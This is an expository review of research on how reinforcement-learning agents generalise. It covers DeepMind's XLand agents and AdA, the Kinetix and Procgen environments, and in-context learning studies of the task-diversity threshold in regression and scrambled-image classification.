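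The hand-authored tasks include familiar games such as capture the flag and hide and seek. In capture the flag, two cubes serve as flags, and a player scores while both are touching the floor of its own base. The best fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way home or was tagged by the opponent and sent back to its starting place. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube home. In hide and seek, the fourth-generation hider turned abruptly as it moved about, while the fifth-generation hider moved away from the seeker and often went up a ramp to put a platform between them. The fifth-generation seeker also stayed close behind its opponent to keep it in sight.

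Neither game had appeared in training, so practice at other games must have produced the improvement. Both still belong to level two or its outer edge. The agents had often played games in which they had to see another player who had a different goal, and hide and seek changes only that player's goal. Capture the flag likewise combines tasks that the designers had included in training, though not together: finding cubes, carrying them to a floor of a certain colour and dealing with interference.

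Another held-out game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players score by holding a coloured sphere, unless the opponent is holding the colour that counters it. The opponent always went for yellow, so the winning choice was purple. The fourth-generation agent picked up spheres more or less at random. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it, which worked, but it never deliberately chose purple. Taking an object that an opponent wants is a habit that helps in many XLand games, and it can work even if the player hasn't figured out which colour beats which.

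The researchers set up a game in which the agent could use either of two equally distant spheres, while the other player wanted one of them. Agents from later in training chose the uncontested sphere more often, although this did not raise their average score. Agents also cooperated more as training went on when they played a version of chicken against copies of themselves. The researchers thought that cooperation might depend on both players being capable enough, since the agents were more likely to dominate opponents from early in training.

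### Tasks the generator could not produce

The best-known result at level three is an improvised ramp. The agent had to get close to a purple pyramid on a raised floor that had no ramp leading to it. It could not have faced this situation in training, because the program that built the worlds never put a target out of reach. The agent first moved around the raised block, then began throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

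Stooke and colleagues thought that the agent might have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or might just have had a habit of stirring things up when it didn't know what to do. In either case, it had not planned the ramp before the slab landed, although a viewer could easily think it had. It did recognise a useful accident and act on it at once, which an agent with a fixed routine would not have done. This is more than the agent in the locked-box example did when it just pushed against the lid, but it falls well short of knowing what opening the box requires.

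The agent showed the same pattern of trial and recognition in a puzzle with three cubes. It had to place the black cube and the yellow cube near the purple one but not near each other, which means putting purple in the middle. It brought the cubes together, then repeatedly looked at and rearranged them for most of a minute until they happened to satisfy the goal, and then stopped. A person would probably have seen the solution in advance. But the agent could not see its reward, so it had to compare the scene with the goal to stop at the right moment.

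The network's internal activity provides evidence that the agent could do this. The researchers grouped the network's patterns of activity and checked whether they could tell from the group alone what was happening in the game. They could identify whether the agent was currently earning reward with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The agent's memory also carried information about whether it was holding something and how far into the round it was, but no comparable record of the predicates in options it was not pursuing. DeepMind's remark that the agents were aware of their bodies and of time seems to rest on measurements of this kind, which show that the network contains the information but don't test for awareness in the usual sense.

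The agent also coped when the researchers changed its goal partway through a round, which never happened in training. On 500 tasks with simple goals and inactive co-players, it did almost exactly as well after the change as when starting afresh.

Other tasks at this level defeated it completely:

- Chasms. The agent had to build a ramp across a gap to reach an object. It fell in and could not get out.
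- Several ramps. The target was several floors up, with no ramps between them. The agent could sometimes improvise one ramp, but it failed when it needed more.
- Leading a follower. The agent had to get another player onto a certain floor, and that player was programmed to follow it. The agent only had to walk to the floor, but it never discovered this.

The first failure clearly comes from the generator, which never produced a training world with a place players could not escape, so the agents had no reason to treat a drop as dangerous. The failure to build several ramps fits the view that the agents built the first ramp by luck, because a method that relies on chance is much less likely to succeed several times in a row. If one attempt works 30% of the time, three in a row work less than 3% of the time.

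To succeed at the third task, the agent would have had to experiment on the other player, for example by moving and watching how that player responded. It had learned to experiment with objects but not with players. The figure of 100% participation excludes tasks that the researchers considered impossible, most of which required the agent to make another player do something. In the third task this was possible, but the agent still scored nothing.

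### Half an hour of further training

Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the final agent on some of the hand-authored tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch on the same tasks for the same number of steps. As a share of the 900-point ceiling, the average results were at least 9% for the networks trained from scratch, 39% for the final agent before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. The networks trained from scratch scored nothing on most of the tasks. The fine-tuned agent even learned to lead the follower to the right floor.

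The researchers report that fine-tuning improved performance by an average of 340%, which seems hard to reconcile with a rise from 39% to 77%. They probably calculated the percentage gain for each task and then averaged those gains. If one task's score goes from 10 points to 100 and another's from 400 to 800, the gains are 900% and 100%, which average 500%, even though the total score only slightly more than doubles. The rise from 39% to 77% gives a better idea of how much more the agent could do.

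This is much stronger evidence of transfer than OpenAI obtained from hide-and-seek, where earlier training gave a slight lead on three of five tasks. But part of the XLand agent's lead may come from basic competence in XLand, which doesn't require a general ability to learn. A new network moves at random and may not find any reward in 100 million steps, leaving it nothing to learn from. The trained agent could already walk, carry things and recognise a goal, so it found rewards early.

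The half hour of practice covered 100 million steps, or about five months of uninterrupted play on a single task at normal speed. By Chollet's standard of skill-acquisition efficiency, the agent learned far faster than a network starting from scratch, but very slowly for a player that already had centuries of practice in the same kind of world.

### What never changed

All these tests took place inside XLand. The agent always had the same body, controls, gadgets and kind of viewpoint. Objects kept the same physical properties, and every goal used the same relations in the same logical form. Even the fine-tuning experiment measured only near transfer. The team did not test level four, learning in a different domain, which would have required something like a card game.

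Humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws, and nobody thinks less of their intelligence for it, so it would be unreasonable to demand that an agent cope with new physics every time. But within those laws people learn a great deal that evolution could not have supplied, such as how metals behave in a forge or how a rocket stays on course. XLand has so few kinds of object that it leaves little of this sort to learn. An agent could know everything about its cubes and ramps without ever having had to find out how an unfamiliar material behaves.

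### The argument in 2021

Some observers nonetheless saw the results as a breakthrough. Kahn (2021), in *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?*, quotes Chris Nicholson, head of Pathmind, which trained industrial AI systems with reinforcement learning: "This is the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Kahn himself called the work a concrete step towards AGI, though only a baby step.

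Nicholson argued in TechTalks' *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* that skills an agent learns for one goal can serve others, just as people learn to grasp objects and then use that skill to hammer or make a bed. He also thought parents would recognise the process in toddlers, who invent small goals, such as taking something out of a cupboard and putting it back, and master them.

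The cupboard is quite a good comparison for self reward-play, in which the agent repeatedly achieves its goal and then undoes it. But the toddler chooses what to do with the cupboard, whereas a program set every goal in XLand, as Nicholson acknowledged. A filter also selected which tasks the agents practised. Toddlers have to make both choices themselves, and the ability to find problems worth solving may be part of what makes their learning general. The XLand agents had no opportunity to show that ability.

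The comparison also assumes that play makes children capable, but research on pretend play gives reason for caution. In *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (2013), the developmental psychologist Angeline Lillard and her colleagues reviewed the evidence that pretending helps children develop and found that it did not support strong causal claims. Pretend play might be essential, it might be one of several routes to the same abilities, or it might merely accompany other things that cause them. They found no compelling evidence that it helped with problem solving. Nicholson's toddler is exploring objects, not pretending, so the review does not refute him. It does show how hard it is to establish that play causes children's intelligence, even after decades of studies. In the XLand experiments, the researchers could test causes more directly because they could remove part of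 the training and measure how much performance fell.

Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told TechTalks that XLand was "more of the same". He doubted that the agents were aware of their bodies or of time, and suggested that they were only tracking changes in the simulation. He added that they would not need 200 billion training steps if they understood the structure of their tasks.

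Raghavachary's doubt about awareness is well founded, because the measurements of the network could not establish it. His argument from 200 billion steps is less conclusive, since a system may acquire understanding slowly. As in the reply to Chollet, a better test is how much more experience the trained agent needs to do something new. The XLand agent needed none for recombinations of familiar parts and up to 100 million steps for harder tasks. The second figure supports his objection better than the 200 billion steps he cited.

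Max Jaderberg, who led the project, made a more limited case for it. He told Kahn that researchers should stop pursuing the best possible performance in one narrow domain and aim for wide performance across many tasks, even if that means less expertise in each. The scoring system reflects this preference by ignoring an agent's best results. By that standard, the project succeeded. Jaderberg also believed it was "one of the essential steps" to general agents, but that depends on whether breadth inside one simulator leads to breadth outside it. TechTalks concluded that the work showed generalization to various tasks within the same environment, and expected the gap between simulation and reality to remain a challenge for a long time.

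Comparing many environments, or one environment at many settings, could help to settle this. In *Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner described the XLand agents as "behaving somewhat competently" and suggested measuring how an agent's ability to generalize changes with the complexity of its problems. A commenter on *Proposal* noted that nobody has a good definition of how diverse a set of problems is, which is a difficulty for the whole approach. XLand partly addresses this because researchers can adjust its worlds and games in known ways, though the commenter thought such environments were expensive and hard to get working. Without a measure of diversity, researchers can learn little from a count of 700,000 games, because two games may differ only in the colour of a sphere.

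Wojciech Czarnecki, another member of the team, told Kahn that general agents might be valuable for specialised tasks that lack enough data or a good simulator, because a generalist would start out adequate and become an expert after a little more training. The fine-tuning results partly support this, since the agent started with some skill and improved. But the improvement took 100 million steps in a fast and perfect simulator, which the tasks Czarnecki described would lack. An agent that could learn a new task from a few minutes of experience would suit them much better, and DeepMind tried to train one in its second version of XLand.

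## AdA: an agent that learns a new task within minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. DeepMind gave AdA several attempts at each unfamiliar task and measured how much it improved. It had judged the first XLand agent mainly on first attempts, and a good first attempt may only mean that training covered something similar. If an agent's score rises over five attempts at a task whose rules it could not have known, it must have learned something during the test. The test answers part of Chollet's objection because it measures how fast the agent acquires a skill as well as how much skill it has. The rest of the objection concerns the training and built-in knowledge behind that ability, and AdA needed a great deal of training.

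### Rules the agent has to discover

XLand 2.0 keeps the generated worlds and first-person view of the original XLand and adds production rules, which change what happens when objects meet. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. For example, a rule might have the condition that a yellow sphere is near a black cube, and a list containing a purple pyramid. When the agent brings the sphere and cube together, both vanish and the pyramid appears.

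Goals are simpler than in 2021: each is a single relation between two things, such as the agent holding a black cube. But the object in the goal may not exist at the start, and the agent may have to trigger as many as four rules in the right order to make it. Tasks in XLand can therefore require a fixed sequence of steps, which the 2021 goal language could not express. The generator also adds up to ten useless objects, as well as dead-end rules that can use up something the agent needs and make the goal impossible to reach. Bauer and colleagues estimate that the system can produce at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

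The generator can hide all or part of a rule. It may show only that a rule exists, leave out one of the objects, or show the two objects but not what the agent has to do with them. The agent cannot know a hidden rule on its first attempt, however skilled it is, and has to discover it by trial and error.

### Trials, episodes and memory

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, an episode consists of one to six trials at the same task. The agent keeps its memory until the episode ends, but the world returns to its starting state after each trial, apart from the direction the agent faces.

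This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes as training agents to adapt rapidly to new tasks from the distribution they trained on. Over billions of steps, the training algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights, which come to encode a way of using memory. The weights stay fixed at test time, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes only from what the agent holds in memory. This is called in-context adaptation.

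One of the hand-written test tasks shows how much memory can help. Only one of three spheres produces the goal object when held, and the agent has time to reach just one sphere per trial and cannot tell in advance which is right. An agent without memory succeeds a third of the time, so it averages two successes in six trials. An agent that remembers the results of earlier trials has a 1/3 chance of success in the first trial and 2/3 in the second, and always succeeds from the third trial on, so it averages 1/3 + 2/3 + 4 = 5 successes.

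Training on reward from the whole episode therefore favours weights that make the agent try something else after a failure and repeat what worked after a success. The agent learns to explore first and then use what it has found, without extra reward for novelty.

However, AdA did not learn to give up reward for information. It receives the number of remaining trials as an input, yet its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. This makes no difference in the sphere task, where AdA can explore without losing reward, but it would matter in a task that offered a small certain reward alongside an unknown option. Bauer and colleagues suggest that AdA's policy may be the best one for XLand, or that their training discouraged giving up reward, since the agent learned from reward in every trial and gave later reward less weight.

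AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can look back over stored moments and give more weight to the relevant ones. In the main experiments it reached back about 1,800 time steps, or six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, did not adapt in these tasks. Adding a mechanism for looking back at stored moments recovered most of the Transformer's advantage. AdA's input also includes its latest action and its latest reward. The first XLand agent's input did not include the reward.

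### Choosing tasks by regret

As in 2021, most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The team tried an updated version of the old filter and a second method based on regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a task and the reward the agent earns. Regret is zero both for tasks the agent has mastered and for impossible tasks, because no policy could do better. High regret means the agent still has something to learn on that task.

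The method, Prioritized Level Replay, is one of several developed in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) for choosing training environments automatically. It significantly narrowed the gap between scores on training and unseen levels in seven of the 16 games in Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extended the idea to choosing a level and an opponent together, because the level and opponent that are each hardest on average may not make the most instructive pair.

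Since nobody knows the best possible reward on most XLand tasks, the researchers estimated regret from the agent's errors in predicting its own reward. At each step the estimate is

|r + γv′ − v|,

where v is the future reward the agent predicts now, r is the reward it then receives, v′ is its prediction one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later reward. If the agent expects 50 points, receives none and a moment later expects only 20, the error is about 30.

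The system kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest average prediction errors and trained AdA only on those. Four times out of five, instead of training AdA, it tested the agent on a new task and added the task to the archive if the error was larger than the smallest one there. It counted only errors from the last trial of an episode, because an agent that is still exploring is expected to make prediction errors. If its predictions are still wrong in the last trial, it can probably do better on the task.

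Both methods worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and the regret method did best when the agent had many trials. The selected tasks became more complex during training, although neither method was designed to make them so.

### One task, trial by trial

In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none. One hidden rule makes a black cube from the right combination of objects, while another destroys objects the agent needs to make it. The world also has ledges the agent can drop from but not climb back up, and the agent can see only a small part of the scene at a time.

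An episode that starts badly goes like this:

1. In the first trial, AdA picks up objects and tries combinations. It triggers the wrong rule, the objects vanish, and it can no longer earn any reward before the reset.
2. In the second trial, the objects are back where they were, but AdA's memory still contains the failure. It tries another combination, a black cube appears, and AdA earns reward for as long as it holds the cube.
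3. In later trials, it goes to the right objects sooner, combines them at once, and has more of the trial left in which to hold the cube.

When AdA had eight trials at a task, it scored almost as well in the last trial as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks. DeepMind calls AdA's early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". AdA does try combinations and act on the results. But a person with hypotheses would probably also explore more boldly with eight trials ahead than with one, and AdA's first trials show no sign of that.

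AdA improved on other tasks too, scoring higher with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator. The largest gain came between one trial and two. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made them worse. A separate version trained for cooperation improved on almost 90% of two-player tasks. In one of these, two copies separated by a wall learned during the episode to pass objects over it in the right order.

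### The comparison with people

The researchers also had 100 people play 30 hand-written tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Each then played every test task once, in an episode of one, two, three, five or eight trials, so about 19 people played each combination of task and number of trials. Before each trial they could read any visible rules for as long as they liked. They also saw a sharper picture than AdA, at 800 × 600 pixels instead of 96 × 72.

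For both AdA and the human players, the median score in the last trial rose with the number of trials. A score of 1 equals the reward AdA earned after fine-tuning on these tasks. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', particularly over the first few trials. Some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also divided each group's scores by its own maximum to compare only the rate of improvement.

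The result supports the claim in the paper's title that AdA adapts on a human timescale within XLand. It doesn't show that AdA and the human players learn equally efficiently in Chollet's sense. AdA had already trained in the same kind of world for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play at normal speed. The players had a lifetime of experience handling objects, but had met production rules only in the 23 practice tasks.

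### What made AdA adapt better

Bauer and colleagues varied the network, its memory and the training tasks to see which of them limited adaptation.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Transformer | 6 million to 265 million weights | Rose with size, most steeply when the agent had more trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Rose with length, even when the whole episode already fitted in memory |
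| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher with the larger pool, with a bigger gain for the larger of two networks |
| Complexity of the worlds | One empty room or 4,000 varied worlds | In the empty room, scores fell once the Transformer had more than 42 million weights; in the varied worlds they rose up to at least 75 million |

The last comparison is the most relevant to open-ended play. Both groups of agents trained on the same 50,000 games, and the empty room had 5,000 arrangements of objects to make up for the missing worlds. The number of tasks was similar, yet only the agents in varied worlds continued to benefit from a larger network. This suggests that the variety of tasks matters as well as their number. However, the two groups had learned from different teachers, so the difference in worlds may not explain the whole effect.

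*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the research leading up to AdA, emphasises that performance improved most when the network, the memory and the task pool grew together. Enlarging only the network could even make performance worse. When trained from scratch, the largest network did much worse than one with 23 million weights, and it outperformed that network only after imitating a smaller teacher for its first 4 billion steps.

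Larger networks also need more computation per step. With the same total computation, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a network of about 57 million weights scored best. The researchers suspected that their software ran large networks inefficiently while the agents played. When they counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks did better. The trend is the kind of evidence that defenders of the approach asked for, but it covers less than a fiftyfold range of network sizes, and every test took place in XLand.

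### What AdA could not learn

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching them destroys them, so the player has to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks. AdA also failed at Transform to Transport, in which the player has to turn a fragile object into something safe to carry and change it back at the destination.

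The version of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-written tasks also failed at both, and so did AdA after a person had shown it the solution. In the demonstrations, a human expert controlled AdA's body for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. Demonstration worked well on a simpler task, where AdA tended to go left towards a black cube when the goal was a yellow cube on the right, but went right after one demonstration. So AdA could use a demonstration to choose between things it already knew how to do, but not to learn a new kind of behaviour.

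(The failures did not all go one way. With all the rules visible, AdA solved a task that involved combining eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off, which the human players failed, probably because it demanded such precise control.)

AdA could also keep learning for only a limited time. After training on episodes of up to six trials, it stopped improving after 13 trials. When the researchers trained agents on up to 24 trials and extended their memory to match, the agents kept improving through episodes of more than half an hour. How long an agent can keep learning thus depends on the episodes it trained on. Even after the longest episode, its memory is wiped, so it has to learn the same task from scratch if it meets it again.

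In the human study, the researchers gave each player the tasks in a different order and kept similar ones apart, because people carry over what they learn from one task to the next. AdA needed no such precaution. Its weights don't change during testing and its memory is empty at the start of every episode, so learning the rules of one game doesn't make it any better at learning the rules of the next.

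The rules also come from a small language. In both training and testing, a condition is one of four relations (touching, near, holding or seeing) or its negation, and the objects come in four shapes and three colours. To learn a new game, AdA only has to find out which rules of a familiar kind are in force. Most of its success is at level two of the four-level scale, though the tasks are more demanding than in 2021 because the agent has to discover part of each one. Spacer Tool is closer to level three because it requires using objects in a way that training hardly ever did. DeepMind again did not test level four.

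### Generated training, human-made tests

Researchers outside DeepMind have had to study these questions in other environments because, as *BuilderBench* (2025) notes, XLand's code is not public. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) used test games that differed from the training games much more than AdA's did. They trained a Transformer on recordings of expert play in 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four. One training game is about a fish that eats smaller fish, and one test game is about a ninja who jumps between ledges. With its weights frozen, the Transformer played the new games better when it had more expert demonstrations in memory, up to a maximum of seven.

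The new tasks here differed more from the training tasks than AdA's did, but the learning was easier because the Transformer could draw on an expert's solution to the same level, while AdA had to discover what worked. In one of the four games, the Transformer only roughly matched a lookup table that repeated the expert's action whenever the same situation came up. That table is close to the one Chollet described as an example of skill without intelligence.

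The main open successor to XLand is *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a two-dimensional physics simulator from the University of Oxford. Its levels consist of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, which can form a walking robot, a car, a pinball table or a lunar lander, so the agent's body changes from level to level, as it never did in XLand. In every level, the agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels and then attempted 74 levels designed by people.

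The Kinetix agent solved most of the small human-made levels on the first attempt and some of the medium ones, but progress on the large ones was slow and erratic. The generator could in principle have produced any of the 74 human-made levels, which puts them at level two, but a random process would hardly ever assemble a working walker. Success on them is therefore better evidence than success on more random levels. However, Kinetix does not test the kind of adaptation that AdA does. Its agent receives the full state of the scene and needs no memory, so any learning on a new level comes from fine-tuning.

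Fine-tuning a general agent sometimes solved levels that training from scratch did not. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Training also gives a small reward for getting closer, which encourages a new agent to drive the wrong way, and an agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had practiced on random levels but had never seen this one, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little fine-tuning made it succeed reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that earlier training made the difference between failure and success on only two of the 74 levels. More often, it just made learning faster, and on one level with many obstacles it made learning slower.

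The Kinetix experiments also suggest that regret-based selection may not work everywhere. In preliminary tests, Prioritized Level Replay did no better than choosing levels at random. The team instead chose levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score peaks at 0.25 for levels the agent solves half the time and falls to zero for levels it always or never solves. Prioritized Level Replay estimates regret from prediction errors, and the estimate may be less accurate in Kinetix, where many generated levels are impossible. AdA's curriculum may therefore have worked partly because XLand's generator builds tasks around a chain of rules that leads to the goal.

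Two projects from 2026 return to learning from memory. *Vintix II* includes Kinetix among the domains for a single in-context learner and holds out six of the human-made levels. The agent trained on the rest, so this test is less strict than the original, in which the agent trained on no human-made levels. *METTA* separates adapting within an episode from gathering evidence across episodes, so the agent can draw on a longer history. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, its advantage over earlier methods was especially large on kinds of task that were absent from training. Those tasks are a bigger departure from training than new combinations of familiar rules, but the robot arm stays the same, and a large advantage over earlier methods can still leave many tasks unsolved.

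## When many tasks produce a general method and when they produce a collection of skills

AdA adapted better when DeepMind enlarged its pool of training tasks, but this result doesn't show what the extra tasks taught it. An agent trained on many tasks may have learned a solution to each and a way to pick the right one, or it may have learned a single method that also works on tasks it never practised. XLand's held-out tasks can closely resemble its training tasks, so both kinds of agent could score well on them. Researchers have told the two apart in much simpler settings by varying the number of training tasks and comparing the network's answers with those of a perfect memoriser. Others have worked out mathematically what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals.

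### Ten thousand levels of one game

Even to handle new levels of a familiar game, an agent needs to train on many different levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the 16 Procgen games and trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each. Every agent trained for 200 million time steps and then played levels it had not seen. With small sets, agents in almost every game did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The number needed depends on how much the levels differ. In MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid-based tasks, 1,000 levels are enough, according to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023).

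In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, agents trained on more levels also scored higher on the training levels themselves. Memorising more levels should be harder, so what these agents learned on one level must have helped them on others.

The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to finish one level to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

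All of this is level one on the four-level scale, which covers new instances of trained tasks. Procgen also doesn't show how the successful agents handled new levels, because nobody can calculate how well an agent that had perfectly memorised 10,000 levels would do on the next one. To find out, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out the best possible answer themselves.

### A memoriser and a general method

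*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression, which means finding the coefficients that link inputs to an output. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each example has eight random numbers and a target, which is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus random noise. A Transformer receives up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target from the examples before it. As with AdA, its weights stay fixed during the test.

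Before training, the researchers drew M lists of coefficients at random, each defining one task, and trained the network only on those M tasks. They varied M up to about a million. In the main comparison, they trained every network on 128 million sequences of examples, so a network with fewer tasks trained on each of them more often.

They compared the network with two predictors:

- The memoriser knows the M training tasks and assumes that no others exist. It checks how well each task fits the examples so far and averages their coefficients, giving better-fitting tasks more weight. The weight of task i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²), where Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments.
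- Ridge regression assumes that the coefficients can be any numbers, with values near zero more likely. For a task with one coefficient, its estimate is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), where x stands for the inputs and y for the targets.

The memoriser has the lowest possible average error on the M training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest possible average error on tasks drawn from the whole range.

Suppose that each task has a single coefficient, which is 1 or −1 in the training tasks and 2 in a new task. The new task's first example has input 1 and target 2, and the second has input 2 and target 4, with no noise in either. For the memoriser, the squared errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5 if the coefficient is 1 and 9 + 36 = 45 if it is −1. The weights are proportional to e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁹⁰, so the memoriser puts almost all the weight on 1. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as (2 + 8) ÷ (1 + 4 +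 0.25) ≈ 1.90. For an input of 3, where the correct answer is 6, the memoriser predicts 3 and ridge regression predicts 5.7. With more examples, the ridge regression estimate gets closer to 2, but the memoriser just puts even more of its weight on 1.

On a training task, the memoriser is more accurate. If the true coefficient is 1 and noise has raised the target for an input of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.7, ridge regression estimates the coefficient at 0.70 and the memoriser estimates it at 0.89. The memoriser is less easily misled by noise because it has only two possible coefficients to weigh.

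### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer performed almost exactly like the memoriser, doing very well on trained tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its errors on new tasks fell towards those of ridge regression. The memoriser also improves as its list grows, since a long list will contain a task close to any new one, but the Transformer improved much faster.

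Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more practice on the same tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra practice made the networks memorise more, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and beyond that point extra practice made the networks behave more like ridge regression, even on tasks they had never seen. The researchers call this turning point the task diversity threshold. It was the same whether they added practice by enlarging each batch of examples or by training for longer.

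Training did not reward this outcome. It reduced errors on the M tasks, where the memoriser has the lowest possible error, so a network above the threshold does slightly worse on its training tasks than it could. The researchers suspect that something in the training process favours simpler solutions. In support of this, the threshold fell when they added a penalty on large weights, although overall performance also got worse. For a small network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it rose when they made the network wider or deeper. A larger network can presumably memorise more tasks before a general formula becomes the easier solution.

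The small networks also show that a general method can appear during training and then fade. With fewer tasks than the threshold, the networks at first became more like ridge regression and later turned towards memorising. The training time before this turn grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above the threshold, the researchers saw no such turn, even when they extended training to 2 million steps.

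These experiments bear on Chollet's objection about densely covered task spaces. The memoriser's score shows how well a predictor can do through dense coverage alone, and the Transformer did much better with the same tasks. It also beat a version of the memoriser that treated each training task as the centre of a cloud of similar tasks, even when the researchers chose the best size for the clouds. When they doubled the number of coefficients to 16 and again to 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

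So variety alone can turn a collection of solutions into a method. But this is a level-two result, because the test tasks came from the same random process as the training tasks, even though the paper calls them "fundamentally new". They are also all linear regression problems.

### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues had found a similar change with images, and they tested it on material from outside the training set. They made new tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels by a random matrix, which makes an image look like static, and shuffled the labels, so a 3 might be labeled 7. The network saw a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next one.

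To tell what a network had learned, they compared its accuracy at the beginning and end of a sequence. As the number of training tasks rose, they saw three patterns:

1. Memorising. The network classified images from trained tasks correctly from the start and gained nothing from further examples.
2. Identifying the task. It improved during a sequence, but only on trained tasks, because the examples told it which of the known scramblings it was dealing with.
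3. Learning. It also improved on scramblings it had never seen.

The third pattern required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, but in some of the regression experiments a larger network raised the threshold. These findings are compatible if a network needs a certain capacity to carry out a learning method at all, and any further capacity makes memorising easier.

The researchers then gave the network scrambled images from other collections. After 99 examples, it had to label the hundredth image. The results below compare its accuracy with that of a network that learned from the same examples by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

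| Images in the test | Transformer trained on scrambled digits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 74% | 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62% | 51% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53% | 38% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19% | 15% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15% | 10% |

The clothing result is the most impressive. The network did as well as one trained on scrambled clothing. Scrambling digits can't produce a picture of a shoe, so this result is level three on the four-level scale. The network barely beat guessing on photographs and house numbers, but gradient descent also did badly on those, so 99 examples may be too few.

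The scrambling probably explains why the skill carried over. It destroyed the shapes of the digits, so the network could not rely on what a 3 looks like. It could still use the fact that images with the same label tend to resemble one another, which is true of both digits and clothing. A method that depends only on this pattern should work wherever the pattern holds. The form of the task also stayed the same, with labelled images shown one after another and ten possible labels.

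### Many similar tasks or fewer different ones

The number of tasks is a poor measure of variety if the tasks are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) returned to linear regression and varied both the number of tasks and how different they were. They treated each task's ten coefficients as an arrow of length one in ten-dimensional space. They trained the network only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed arrow, then tested it on arrows in every direction, including almost the opposite one, where the output falls whenever the training tasks would make it rise.

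When the training angle was below about 120°, the network did well only inside the region it had trained on. Above 120°, it did about equally well in all directions, including those left out of training. With noisy targets, the change came at about 135°. Using two, three or ten layers made no difference.

The researchers also varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the network only memorised. With many similar tasks, it learned a method that worked inside the training region but failed outside it. It learned a method for the whole space only when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread. This suggests that an agent trained on millions of variants of a few game themes could learn only the narrower method, and that testing it on held-out variants of those themes would not reveal this.

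Goddard and colleagues correctly present their result as generalization from part of the task space to the whole, but the part is very large. In ten dimensions, arrows within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of all directions. The case is stronger in three dimensions, where the change also came at about 120° but the training region covers only 75% of directions. The network did have to generalize some distance beyond its training, since the most distant test arrows were about 55° from the nearest arrow it could have trained on. From a training angle of only 45°, it also did better outside its training region than this experiment's equivalent of the memoriser, which is based on the assumption that every task lies inside that region.

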